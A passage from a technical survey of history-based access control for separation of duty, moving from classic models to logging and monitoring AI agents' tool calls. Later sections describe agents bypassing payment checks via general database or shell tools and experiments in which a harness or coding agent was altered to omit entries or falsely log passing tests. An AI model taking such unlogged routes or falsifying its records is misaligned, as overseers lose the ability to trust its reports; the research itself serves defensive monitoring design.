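Having two commands for each step also stops two clerks from paying the same voucher. As soon as Harry begins, the system deletes *approve′* from the voucher's own cell, so any other clerk who tries to begin fails the first condition. But if Harry never finishes, nobody can issue the payment, because none of Ammann and Sandhu's commands puts *approve′* back. *Secure Role-Based Workflow Models* (Kandala and Sandhu, 2002) adds an operation that aborts a task and returns it to its initial state, but only the person who started the task may use it. An AI agent that crashed halfway through a payment could not abort the task, so the system would need another way to recover.

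The other operators can also be translated into commands. An anchor becomes a test that a right is present, so the project leader who agrees to the purchase order must already have *requisition′* in their cell. Votes are more awkward. The simplest translation has one pair of commands for three supervisors who approve together, another for a manager and a supervisor, and another for two managers. Letting people approve at different times requires extra rights to count the approvals so far. A short voting expression can turn into a very large number of commands, so Ammann and Sandhu wanted a program to do the translation.

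An error in their own paper shows why this is a good idea. The purchase order with two anchors has six steps and therefore twelve commands. The command that begins the manager's second approval puts the new right in the project leader's cell. With the commands as printed, the manager could never complete the approval, and the order would be stuck.

### Testing for an absent right

The classical access matrix models could not express the condition *prepare′* ∉ [*C*, *V*] because their commands could test only whether a right was present. This restriction was deliberate. In the original access matrix model, Lampson took the position that access should depend on the rights people have, not on the rights they lack, and Saltzer and Schroeder made this a basic principle of protection.

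A practical reason to agree with them is that missing records are much more dangerous for rules based on history than for ordinary permissions. If an ordinary system loses the record of a right, it refuses somebody who should have had access, and that person will probably complain. When a rule tests for the absence of a record, losing that record can allow access that should have been refused. If *prepare′* disappears from Tom's cell, the system lets Tom pay his own voucher, and he has no reason to report the fault.

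Sandhu and Ganta (1993) showed formally, in *On Testing for Absence of Rights in Access Control Models*, that dynamic separation of duty does not need more expressive power than the classical models have, although Ammann and Sandhu had argued informally that it did. For every right, they add a complementary right that means "does not have it". For example, everyone starts with a right that means "has not prepared this voucher", and the system deletes it from Tom's cell when he prepares the voucher. The command to begin issuing can then test for this right.

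Creating a new voucher is difficult because the system has to put complementary rights in the voucher's cell for every existing subject, and a single command can change only a fixed number of cells. Sandhu and Ganta's construction therefore handles the subjects one at a time and blocks all other commands until it finishes. With *n* existing subjects, creating one voucher takes *n* + 2 commands. Vouchers count as subjects in Ammann and Sandhu's translation, so each open voucher adds one more command. Sandhu and Ganta accepted that this would not be feasible in a real system. They left open whether anyone could prove that the absence test had a real advantage.

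Tripunitara and Li, in *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models*, proved that the classical model cannot simulate the model with absence tests under a stricter definition of equivalence. Their definition requires every state that one system can reach to have a matching state in the other, with the same answers to all questions about who has which rights. In the model with absence tests, creating one subject can determine the answers to any number of questions about absent rights at once. A command in the classical model can determine only a limited number, so the system has to pass through intermediate states that match nothing in the original. The proof assumes that the classical model answers questions only about rights that are present, and they leave open the case where it can also answer questions about absent rights. Still, their result fits the practical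 experience that checking one cell is much easier than maintaining complementary rights in thousands.

### Keeping safety analysis feasible

Allowing absence tests everywhere makes it harder for administrators to determine whether a given person could ever obtain a given right over a given object through some series of permitted commands. This is called the safety problem. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had shown that no method can solve it for access matrices in general. Later models, including the typed one that Ammann and Sandhu used, made the analysis feasible for policies of practical interest.

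General use of absence tests would undo much of this. Ammann and Sandhu cite Budd, who showed in 1983 that an access matrix with such tests can encode the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Roughly, a right can represent a variable, which is true if the right is present and false if it is absent, and the commands can grant a final right only if the formula is true. An administrator would have to solve the formula to find out whether anyone could ever obtain that final right. The safety problem is therefore NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

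Ammann and Sandhu dealt with this by restricting where the tests may appear. Only commands that a program has translated from a transaction control expression may test for absence, and those commands use rights that nothing else in the system uses. Administrators can then analyse the rest of the system separately with existing methods. Ammann and Sandhu thought inspection would be enough to analyse the expressions themselves. In the voucher example, clerks can obviously obtain the rights to prepare and issue, and supervisors the right to approve.

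Inspection seems reasonable for short expressions, but it establishes fairly little. It shows that clerks can issue payments, which was already clear, but whether Tom can issue a payment on his own voucher depends on whether the translator put the absence test in the right command.

### Limits of the expressions

Somebody has to write the expression before the work starts. That is easy for vouchers, which nearly all follow the same route, but harder when work can return to an earlier step. Suppose a supervisor may return a voucher for correction as often as necessary. Because this is repetition, Sandhu's definition makes the voucher a persistent object, and the system no longer keeps its complete history. The organisation could instead allow, say, two corrections and write out the steps for each, but the expression would be longer and a voucher that needed a third correction would get stuck.

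Kandala and Sandhu's 2002 workflow model is more flexible. In one of their examples, an application that fails its initial review goes to a separate task for correcting errors and then returns to review, and this can repeat. But someone still has to define every task and the links between them in advance. An AI agent that plans its own work may well request an action that is not in the expression. The system would then have to refuse an action that might be harmless or allow one that the rule does not cover. This is one reason for the newer policy languages that describe sequences of calls more loosely.

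The expressions also control only the changes that go through them. Sandhu's first defence, like Clark and Wilson's, is to let users change data only by running certified programs. If Tom has a maintenance login that lets him edit account balances, he can pay himself without using a voucher, and every voucher in the system will still show three different names.

An AI agent could get around the rule in the same way if it had a general tool, such as one that runs any database command. Even if an organisation's payment tool checks each voucher's history perfectly, an agent that can also change the same accounts through a database tool can move the money without those checks running.

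## How much history an access check must store

To apply a history-based rule, a monitor must check whether the requester has already acted on the object. A transaction control expression keeps that information on the object, but a system can also keep it in the log, in a table or in a list for each user. A monitor's decision state is the compact data it keeps in place of the full log to decide the next request. The choice of decision state affects how much the system stores, how long each check takes and which rules the monitor can enforce.

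### Logs, matrices and labels

The simplest design stores only the log, with no separate decision state. The monitor adds each action to the log, and when Tom asks to issue the payment on voucher 101, it searches the log for anything Tom has done to that voucher. Because the log contains every action, the monitor can apply any rule, including one that the organisation adopts next year. But searching the whole log takes longer as the log grows. An index that lists the entries for each voucher removes most of this search time, because the monitor then reads only the two or three entries for voucher 101.

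Simon and Zurko describe history as a three-dimensional matrix of bits, indexed by principal, action and target. The bit for Tom, prepare and voucher 101 starts at 0 and changes to 1 when Tom prepares the voucher. To check whether Tom has already acted on the voucher, the monitor reads the bits for Tom and voucher 101, one for each action. The matrix extends the one that Brewer and Nash used for the Chinese Wall, which recorded only which users had accessed which objects.

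In Simon and Zurko's Adage toolkit, administrators write rules about this history with a few constraints:

- `HasDone` allows an action only if a given user has already performed another action on a given target.
- `NeverDid` allows it only if that user has never performed the other action on the target.
- `NeverUsed` allows it only if that user has never done anything to the target.

The user in the constraint can be the requester, a particular person or anyone with a certain relationship to the requester. The constraint `SomeoneFromEach` requires an approval from each of several teams, and `DifferentOneFromEach` also requires a different person for each team.

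Adage first compares the roles attached to the principal, the action and the target, then selects the rules that apply. It checks the history last, when it tests those rules' constraints. If a clerk without the supervisor role asks to approve a voucher, Adage can deny the request without looking up the clerk's past actions.

A bit matrix does not record when an action happened, how often, or in what order. The monitor can still enforce an order by checking the matrix at each step. If the rule for issuing a payment requires a 1 in somebody's approval bit, nobody can issue the payment until someone has approved it.

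Nash and Poland keep the history in a label on each object. The label has one slot for each type of transaction in the system, and each slot holds a user ID or one of two markers, "not permitted" and "not yet executed". When Tom enters an invoice, his user ID replaces the marker in the slot for entering. Before each transaction, the monitor makes three checks:

1. The user's own list of authorised transactions includes this type.
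2. The object's label permits this type.
3. The user's ID does not appear in the slot for any other type.

The markers are useful for more than separation of duty. If two transactions are alternatives, the system can mark one "not permitted" as soon as somebody starts the other. If somebody corrects the price on an invoice that a purchasing officer has already verified, the system can reset the verification slot to "not yet executed" so that somebody has to verify the invoice again.

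Resetting a slot also erases a name, much as reassigning a step does in Sandhu's expressions. If Harry re-enters an invoice that Tom first entered, Harry's ID replaces Tom's, and the label no longer stops Tom from verifying it. If Harry changed only one figure, Tom would be verifying mostly his own work.

### Blacklists and the third action

Crampton's monitor stores what each user may no longer do, rather than what the user has done. Suppose the rule is that nobody may both prepare and issue the same voucher. When Tom prepares voucher 101, the monitor adds "issue 101" to Tom's blacklist. For each later request that the rule covers, it checks the blacklist first, and checks Tom's ordinary permissions only if the blacklist does not forbid the action.

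| Request | Decision | Tom's blacklist afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tom prepares 101 | Allow | Issue 101 |
| Tom issues 101 | Refuse | Issue 101 |
| Harry issues 101 | Allow | Empty |

Crampton assumes that each step on a voucher happens only once, so the monitor can delete the entry after Harry issues the payment. This keeps the lists short. If somebody could reopen the voucher for a second payment, deleting the entry would let Tom issue it.

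A blacklist works for two conflicting actions, because the first action completely determines what to forbid, but it does not work for a rule that nobody may do all three voucher steps. After Tom prepares the voucher, he may still approve it or issue the payment, but not both. If the monitor blacklists both steps, it blocks work that the rule allows. If it blacklists neither and Tom then approves the voucher, it has no record that he prepared it, and so has no basis for blocking the payment.

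Crampton did not want to keep a full history, but he sketched another possibility, which was to put the remaining actions on the blacklist as a set. After Tom prepares voucher 101, his blacklist contains the set {approve, issue}. If he approves the voucher, the monitor deletes "approve" from the set. Only "issue" is left, so the monitor refuses if he asks to issue the payment. (The paper prints the wrong pair of actions at this point, but the rest of the example makes the intention clear.)

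The remaining set is simply F, the steps in the task, without D(Tom, 101), the steps Tom has already taken. The monitor could therefore store D(Tom, 101) directly, using one bit for each step:

| Event | Prepare | Approve | Issue | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom prepares 101 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| Tom approves 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Allow |
| Tom asks to issue 101 | 1 | 1 | Would become 1 | Refuse |

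The monitor refuses any request that would set all three bits to 1. The same method works for a task with any number of steps, and it does not need the times of the actions or a list of repeated ones. An organisation can therefore enforce rules that cover more than two actions without storing a complete history.

Storing D also makes it easier to change the rules. Tom's blacklist contains only the actions forbidden to him by the rules in force when he acted. Suppose Tom prepares a voucher on Monday, and on Tuesday the organisation decides that nobody may approve a voucher they prepared. His blacklist has no entry for approving that voucher, so a monitor using the blacklist would let him approve it. D(Tom, 101) still shows that he prepared the voucher, so a monitor using D can apply the new rule at once.

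### State machines

A monitor can also work as an automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each event. The monitor stores the current state, uses it to check the next request and updates it after each action. Fred Schneider described these security automata in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). One of his examples stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file. It needs two states, one for before the program has read a file and one for after.

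Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations each happen at an identifiable step. Separation of duty is a safety property because the violation happens when one person takes the step that completes a forbidden combination. Such a monitor cannot enforce a rule that every valid voucher must eventually be paid, because there is no step it could refuse to prevent the violation.

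The RGL250, the banking device that Nash and Poland describe, is an example of a small state machine. Each payment instruction is in one of four states: unauthorised, authorised by the Green team, authorised by the Yellow team, or authorised by both. Two bits are enough to store the state, and the teams can authorise in either order. The device records the officers' names for auditors, but does not need them to decide whether an instruction has both approvals, because a static rule prevents any officer from belonging to both teams.

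A voucher that any three people may handle needs more states, because the monitor has to remember who they were. With 500 people and a fixed order of steps, the voucher may be new, prepared by one of 500 people, approved by one of the other 499, or paid. Once the payment has gone out, the monitor does not need the names for another decision. The number of states is:

1 + 500 + (500 × 499) + 1 = 250,002

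A single state therefore fits in 18 bits, which can represent 262,144 different values. The organisation would still want the names for an audit, but it could keep them in the log.

Philip Fong's *Access Control by Tracking Shallow Execution History* (2004) examines monitors that store even less. They keep only a shallow history, which records which events have occurred but not their order or number. Fong proved that these monitors can enforce fewer policies than security automata in general, but that they can still enforce several well-known ones, including the Chinese Wall. The bit matrix and D are both shallow histories.

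A monitor that stores only the set of past events cannot enforce some rules about their order. Suppose somebody can amend a voucher after its approval, and a clerk may issue the payment only if the approval came after the last amendment. The monitor should allow the payment after "amend, approve" but not after "approve, amend". Both histories give the same set of events, so the monitor must treat them alike.

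One extra bit solves this. After each event, the monitor calculates whether the voucher still has a valid approval:

*valid now* = *approve now* or (*valid before* and not *amend now*)

The bit becomes 1 when a supervisor approves the voucher and returns to 0 when somebody amends it. Temporal logic can express this condition as "no amendment since the approval", and a monitor for rules about the past can update the values of a formula's parts in this way after each event without rereading the log. Nash and Poland get the same result by resetting the slot for verification, so their label can enforce some rules that a shallow history cannot.

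### An illustrative case

Consider an invented organisation with 500 principals, 40 types of action and 2 million vouchers. Each voucher goes through three steps in a fixed order, and three different people must take them. A dense bit matrix, which reserves a bit for every possible combination, needs:

500 × 40 × 2,000,000 = 40 billion bits = 5 GB

Only 6 million of those bits, about one in 6,700, ever become 1, because each voucher has three events. The organisation could instead store 6 million entries, one for each event, or put three 16-byte names on each voucher, which would take 96 MB. The sizes below cover only the data for the decision, not indexes or other overhead.

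| Design | Changed after an action | Read before the next action | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log without an index | One new entry | The whole log | 6 million entries |
| Dense bit matrix | One bit | Up to 40 bits | 5 GB |
| Label with three names | One name | Up to three names | 96 MB |
| Blacklist for each user | Entries for the steps now forbidden or finished | The requester's entries for the voucher | At most two entries per open voucher |
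| Automaton | One state | One state | 4.5 MB |

Searching the whole log before every step would be by far the slowest design. The monitor would read about 18 trillion entries while processing the 2 million vouchers. With an index by voucher, it would read no entries before a voucher's first step, one before the second and two before the third, for a total of 6 million.

A label is smaller if it has slots only for the transaction types its task uses. Nash and Poland suggest reserving a slot for every transaction type in the system, which they consider practical because commercial systems have reasonably few types. Here that would take 40 slots per label instead of three, and 1.28 GB in total instead of 96 MB. Moving finished vouchers to an archive would save more space than any change of format. If only 20,000 vouchers were open at once, their three-slot labels would take less than 1 MB.

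An account is harder because it may stay open for decades, so a complete list of its debits can grow without limit. But D(Tom, account) never needs more than 40 bits, one for each type of action, however many times Tom debits the account. For all 500 principals, that is 2,500 bytes per account. These bits could support a rule that nobody who has ever debited an account may close it. Sandhu's expression for an account does not keep enough names to enforce that rule. The rule might not be very useful, though, because after a few years almost every clerk could have debited the account.

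The dense matrix would also work badly with AI agents if each run of an agent had its own principal. With 100 runs for each of the original 500 principals, there would be 50,000 principals and the matrix would grow to 500 GB. Labels with three names would stay at 96 MB because each voucher would still have three steps. Both designs would also need a way to identify which runs belonged to the same responsible party.

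### Programs that lose rights as they run

Some of the best evidence on the speed of history checks comes from work on mobile code, the small programs that web browsers in the 1990s could download and run. Browsers usually decided what a program could do based on where it came from or who had signed it. *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) describes Deeds, a system for Java that also bases this decision on what the program has already done.

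One Deeds policy lets a program read local files only if it has never opened a network connection, and open a connection only if it has never opened a local file for reading. This stops a program from reading a private file and then sending its contents away. To enforce the policy, Deeds needs to store only two true-or-false values, which record whether the program has opened a local file for reading and whether it has opened a connection. Another policy sorts programs into browsers, editors and command shells by their first actions, then limits each program to the actions allowed for its group.

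Edjlali and colleagues decided against a general log because Java programs make so many requests. They cite earlier work that found roughly 30,000 crossings between protection domains per second of processor time in common Java workloads. Searching a log at that rate would probably be too slow, so each policy keeps its own summary. True-or-false values, counters and short lists were enough for all the policies they considered. Some rules also need times. For example, to require the same request from three out of five people within an hour, a monitor could store the time of each person's latest request.

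Edjlali and colleagues measured the overhead of Deeds with a program that repeatedly opened and closed files. They attached up to ten checks to each attempt to open a file, and each check read one true-or-false value and updated another. The overhead was 1.8% with one check and 4.3% with ten. This is good evidence that a small decision state can be fast, but weaker evidence about a large business system, because Deeds did not have to find one voucher among millions, and opening a file is fairly slow compared with reading a true-or-false value.

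Deeds had a larger effect on startup time, adding between 0.4 and 5.6 seconds across seven Java applications. Before running a program, Deeds must collect all its code and calculate a hash, a short value that serves as the program's identity. This stops a program that the user has shut down from coming back under another name. For the slowest application, the hash alone took 2.9 seconds. At least at startup, then, identifying a program took longer than checking its history. Deeds also refuses to run programs that load more code as they go, because it cannot identify all their code in advance.

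Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, reduce history to the set of rights a program still has. They were responding to a weakness in Java and Microsoft's Common Language Runtime, which both checked rights by looking at the stack, the list of calls that have not yet finished. This check protects trusted code when untrusted code calls it, but it ignores code that has already finished. For example, a trusted program might call an untrusted plug-in that changes the name of the file the program is about to delete. The plug-in is off the stack by the time the program deletes the file, so the check allows the program to delete the wrong one.

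Abadi and Fournet give each piece of code a fixed set of rights, usually according to its origin. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system updates the current rights:

*new rights* = *old rights* ∩ *rights of this code*

If the program starts with the rights to read, write and delete, and the plug-in may only read, only the right to read remains after the plug-in has run. The attempt to delete the file therefore fails. One variable can hold the current rights, so the system does not need a list of everything that has run. If the set of possible rights is small and fixed, the variable can be a few bits.

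However, a program may lose rights it legitimately needs. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann later wrote that history-based control of this kind is safe but may prevent authorised code from running. In the example, the program could not delete any file after calling the plug-in, even one unrelated to the plug-in. Abadi and Fournet let code explicitly restore rights, but only those in its own fixed set. This can fix the problem, but programmers then have to decide where restoring rights is safe.

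These shrinking rights depend on which code has run rather than on what each person did to each voucher, so they do not enforce separation of duty by themselves. They are similar to a blacklist, though, because in both cases an event removes a future option and the monitor does not need to store the event itself. Crampton cites both this work and Deeds as starting points for his blacklists.

### Were history-based checks impractical?

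Clark and Wilson explained their doubts about dynamic separation of duty in a paper in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989). They thought tracking who had taken each step might match real business needs better than fixed assignments. But somebody would have to define the valid sequences of steps and the allowed ways of dividing them among people. The system would also have to keep a record of each sequence in progress and work out which sequence each new step belonged to.

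Clark and Wilson hoped operating systems could eventually do some of this, but admitted that "we do not know how to do this". They therefore made dynamic tracking optional in their proposed criteria for evaluating secure systems. They gave no estimate of storage or speed, and their doubts were mainly about how to describe the work to the computer. They also mentioned that William Murray had described an implementation of some of these ideas in an application at IBM.

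Sandhu replied in 1990 that dynamic separation was not very difficult, although it needed new mechanisms. He urged other researchers to treat it as a requirement. He argued convincingly that a voucher's history takes little space, but he reported no measurements. With his expressions, he also answered Clark and Wilson's question about notation better than their question about how an operating system would recognise the steps.

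Nash and Poland, also writing in 1990, had more practical experience. They reported that their labels had been very effective and added little data or checking time. They did not give figures, name the system or say how many objects it handled, so their report is evidence that somebody had made the method work, but not of how well it would scale. They also warned that unless designers understand how the transactions relate to one another, an unusual but valid label might allow a transaction that leaves the data in an invalid state.

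Crampton wrote in 2003 that he believed keeping a record of all access requests would have unacceptable performance overheads. He expected blacklists to be faster, but he had tested neither claim and listed developing the software as future work. His concern is reasonable if the monitor searches an unindexed log before each step. It does not apply to a label or to D, where the amount the monitor reads need not grow with the number of earlier vouchers.

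Crampton also doubted that the model of Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri would scale to large applications. Their model calculates all the valid ways to carry out a workflow and allows a request only if it belongs to one of them. This is difficult to scale because there can be many possible ways to continue a workflow, even when its history is short. A monitor that only checks whether Tom has acted on a voucher does not need this calculation.

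Of these verdicts, only the one on Deeds came with published measurements. Simon and Zurko gave none for Adage, and Abadi and Fournet thought detailed measurements would not mean much until somebody had built their design into the Common Language Runtime. The evidence is thin on both sides, but the claim that history-based checks were inherently impractical looks wrong. The computer used to test Deeds had 512 MB of memory. The 5 GB matrix in the illustrative case would have needed about ten times that, but the 96 MB of labels would have fitted easily.

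### Costs other than storage

A small decision state is useful only if the monitor can recognise the steps. Clark and Wilson noted that operating systems worked with operations such as "read" and "write", while separation of duty depends on operations such as "create" and "approve". An operating system might treat preparing a voucher and approving it as writes to the same file. The application can distinguish the two steps, but Sandhu complained that databases and operating systems offered so little support that developers had to build the controls from scratch for every application.

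Adage was meant to avoid this repeated work. Simon and Zurko said that any distributed application could use its rules with minimal extra programming. Keeping the programming minimal limited Adage to simple sequences, in which one action depends on an earlier one. It could not follow a task with branches and loops, because that would require the application and the authorisation system to share a description of the task. At the time, systems that shared one depended on a particular workflow product.

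Tool calls may make the steps easier to recognise. A call to a tool named "approve voucher" contains the business operation and the voucher number, so a monitor does not have to infer them from a series of writes. If the agent uses a general database tool instead, the monitor has to interpret the database command.

The history may also be split between applications. Suppose Tom creates a purchase order in one application and authorises the payment in another. Each application may have a perfect record of its own steps, but neither record shows that Tom did both. Combining the records would take little space, but both applications would have to send their actions to the same monitor and use matching names for Tom and the purchase. The monitor would also have to respond whenever either application needed a decision.

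The names must also be reliable. Clark and Wilson pointed out that if one user gives a password to another, the second user can act as two people and break the separation of duty. They wanted systems with strong integrity requirements to use hand-held devices that respond to a challenge from the computer, because lending someone a device is harder than telling them a password. Adage groups all the principals of one user under an "actor", but Simon and Zurko acknowledged that the system could not guarantee the group was complete, so administrators had to check this by other means.

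Sometimes an organisation gives one person two identities on purpose. The manufacturer of the RGL250 suggested that a manager in a small branch could also act as an authorising officer. According to Nash and Poland, the branch would give the manager two identities on the device. They assumed that some banks' security staff had accepted this arrangement because the manager could not improperly switch between roles without colleagues noticing. The device would record two different users, and however much history it stored, that history would not show that they were the same person.

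## What a log of agent tool calls must record

A monitor can work out D(Tom, 101), the steps Tom has already taken on voucher 101, only if the log records those steps in enough detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the single tool call as the unit to authorise and record. It describes a call by the chain of principals behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments (the inputs to the operation), the authority the agent received, the time and the evidence of where the request came from. Enforcing a separation rule requires most of these, plus the outcome of the call and a link to any approval.

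Suppose Tom runs two AI agents. Agent 3 has prepared voucher 101, and agent 8 now asks to pay it. A useful entry for the second request might look like this:

```
sequence number:    4127
principal:          agent 8
responsible party:  Tom
action:             issue payment
object:             voucher 101
arguments:          payee Acme, amount $500
outcome:            refused
approval:           no. 62, by Dick, for payee Acme, amount $500
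```

The monitor refused because Tom had already prepared the voucher through agent 3. If the log lacked any one of these fields, the monitor could make a mistake:

| Missing field | What can go wrong with voucher 101 |
|---|---|
| Principal | The log shows that somebody prepared the voucher, but not whom to stop from paying it. |
| Responsible party | Agent 3 prepares the voucher and agent 8 pays it. They are different principals, so the monitor allows the payment. |
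| Action | Agent 3 did something to the voucher, but it may only have read it. |
| Object identifier | Agent 3 prepared some voucher, but the monitor cannot tell which. |
| Arguments | Dick's agent calls a "review voucher" tool with the decision "reject", and the monitor counts the call as an approval. |
| Outcome | Agent 3 tries to prepare the voucher and fails, so Harry does it. The monitor counts the failed attempt and stops Tom from paying. |
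| Order | Somebody amends the voucher around the time Dick approves it, and the monitor cannot tell which came first. |
| Approval tied to content | Dick approves a payment of $500, and an agent pays $5,000 on the same voucher. |

A log can include every action and still lack the information needed to check a particular rule. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a log that records each call to a database but leaves out the query and the result. They prove that if checking a rule requires a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied. For example, a log of payments without voucher numbers cannot show whether anyone paid their own voucher. An auditor can report that the question is undecidable, but a monitor still has to allow or refuse the call.

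Existing logs often lack the fields that history-based rules use. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed records of agents' runs through a monitor. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without these fields, the monitor's general rules caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

### Approvals tied to content

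The approval field is probably the hardest to get right. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which user request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted it. For a voucher, the entry has to identify the exact payee and amount that Dick approved, so the monitor can compare them with the payment the agent is about to make.

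*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The approval must name the recipient and contain a hash of the attachment, a value that changes if the file does. In one case, the agent's log records that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, which shows only that somebody using that account confirmed something. The server that issues approvals has no record of one for that recipient and file, so the email violated the policy.

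Standards may not require enough detail for this comparison. Zhao examined a September 2026 internet draft on managing the identities of AI agents, which lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. These fields include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient.

An entry also needs to show how many times the agent has used an approval. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries a step or restarts after a crash can act several times on one approval. If a payment times out and the agent tries again, Dick's single approval could lead to two payments of $500. Shah and Kathrotia's record format therefore includes a count of uses.

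Keeping every argument in full would expose private data to people who do not need it, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns against retaining everything. A monitor can often work without the full arguments. For example, it can check that the payment matches the approval by comparing a hash of the approved details with a hash of the requested ones, while the details themselves stay in a separate store with restricted access.

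### One voucher, several routes

An agent may be able to reach the same voucher in several ways. Surapani and colleagues list database queries, file operations, command-line programs and browser automation among the ordinary capabilities that agents can call. Suppose agent 3 prepared voucher 101 with the accounts department's own tool. Agent 8 could then try to pay it by any of these routes:

| Route | What the log might contain | How to identify the voucher |
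|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | `issue_payment(voucher=101)` | Read the argument |
| Database query | `UPDATE vouchers SET paid = true WHERE supplier = 'Acme'` | Find out which rows the command changes |
| Shell command | `./pay.sh march.csv` | Read the file and know what the script does with it |
| Browser | A click at position (640, 412) | Find out which button was there and which voucher the page showed |

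The separation rule works only if all four entries resolve to voucher 101. Suppose the database calls the same voucher row 88213, and the monitor has no record linking the two names. When agent 8 asks to change row 88213, the monitor finds no earlier action by Tom on that row and allows the request. If two offices each have a voucher 101, the monitor treats them as one object and blocks Tom from paying one because he prepared the other. The organisation therefore needs a permanent identifier for each voucher that is never reused, and a reliable way to translate the voucher's other names into it.

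For the database query, this translation depends on the data at the time. Acme might have one unpaid voucher when the monitor checks and three when the command runs. The database could list the matching rows and lock them until the command finishes, so the monitor checks exactly the vouchers that will change. A shell script is harder to translate because its effects may depend on other files and programs. If the monitor cannot determine which vouchers a script will touch, the safe choice is to refuse the script.

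The log must link each click in a browser to what was on the screen. Shah and Kathrotia suggest recording a hash of the screenshot and the regions the agent could have clicked, then linking the click to one of those regions. They note that software that works only from the image can help locate the click afterwards. Labelling the source of on-screen content while the agent runs requires matching a position on the screen to the structure of the page. Finding the voucher number before the click would presumably require the same matching.

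When several agents or organisations work on one purchase, someone must ensure they all use the same identifiers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the job of keeping audit trails coherent to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. But that operator may not control the accounting database, so it would still need each system's owner to supply translations between identifiers.

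An organisation can avoid much of this work by giving agents only the payment tool. This makes the agents less flexible, but a monitor that has to interpret arbitrary scripts is likely to make mistakes.

### Where to record the calls

The software around a model that passes on its tool calls, often called a harness, usually also writes the log. An organisation could also record calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the application that processes the payment, or in the operating system on which the agent runs.

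| Recording point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The model's requests, their arguments and the task they belong to | Anything the harness drops or misreports, and actions by people or other agents |
| Tool gateway | Calls that pass through it, including those it refuses | Calls by other routes, and changes the target makes later |
| Target application | Changes to the voucher made through the application, with its real identifier | Requests refused earlier, direct changes to the database, and often which agent was using a shared account |
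| Operating system | Programs started, files changed and whether each program reported an error | The business meaning of the action, and what happens on other computers |

The target application or its database is probably the best place to record completed payments, since the tool, the script and the browser all have to change the same data. But its records may not show who is responsible. In another of Zhao's invented cases, a mail gateway shows four external emails from the agent's account while the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each email, and that each entry in the agent's log include an identifier linking it to the corresponding entries elsewhere.

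*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording groups of agents, puts recorders outside the agents to log calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. But if an agent reaches the payment system without going through a recorder, that action gets no number and leaves no gap.

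In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when two recording points disagree. They altered a harness so that when a software test failed, it reported a pass to both the model and its own log. A separate record of the model's traffic also contained the false result, because the harness had sent it to the model. But the operating system had recorded that the test program ended with an error. Its record revealed the false result in all 11 runs where the harness hid a failure, and raised no alarm in 14 runs where the harness reported results accurately.

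Shah and Kathrotia injected 120 faults into agents' runs. A log of tool calls alone detected 16.7% of them, compared with 98.3% for their fuller record. These figures are fairly weak evidence about vouchers, because many of the faults concerned things like the agent's memory or summaries of earlier text, and Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the fuller record. But in one relevant fault, an agent reused an old approval after its software had returned to an earlier state, and the log of tool calls did not reveal it.

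### Why an unaltered log may be incomplete

A hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, can reveal changes to existing entries but not actions that were never logged. A log can be tamper-evident without being complete, and vice versa.

Zhao gives a short proof that no amount of protection for an agent's own log can establish completeness. The proof assumes that the agent and the team that runs it write their own log. They may leave actions out but never invent any. Other parties, such as the operators of a mail gateway, keep accurate records that the agent's team cannot change. An auditor wants to check the claim that the agent had a valid approval for every email it sent. The auditor may answer "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable", and must never give either of the first two answers wrongly. The argument then goes as follows:

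1. Suppose two possible histories would leave the auditor with exactly the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other. The auditor must give the same answer in both cases. Either definite answer would be wrong in one of them, so the answer has to be "undecidable".
2. A single exception is enough to contradict the claim. If the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete list of approvals contains none that covers it, the claim is false in every history that fits those records.
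3. Now suppose the auditor reads only the agent's log, which shows emails *a* and *b*, both with approvals. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent *c* without an approval and left it out. The log is the same in both, so by step 1 the auditor can never answer "supported".
4. Approvals have the same problem. If only the agent's own software recorded that a person approved an email, or the independent record leaves out the recipient, there is another possible history with the same records in which nobody approved that email to that recipient.
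5. Signing the log, chaining its entries or depositing copies of the hashes with an outsider does not help. Leaving out *c* changes none of the entries that the agent did write, so all these checks succeed in both histories.

The same reasoning applies to a claim that no responsible party both prepared and paid the same voucher. If agent 3 prepared voucher 101 through an unlogged database query, the log may contain only agent 8's payment, just as it would if Harry had prepared the voucher by an unlogged route.

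The proof is convincing, but it mostly spells out what its assumptions already imply. The hard part in practice is finding an independent record in which every relevant action must appear. Zhao states that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and did not test the method on real agents. The assumption that agents never invent entries is also optimistic.

### The 28-case experiment

Dai and colleagues, whose results Zhao cites, tested both omissions and inventions. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and then altered aider to falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, with the claim that all the tests had passed.

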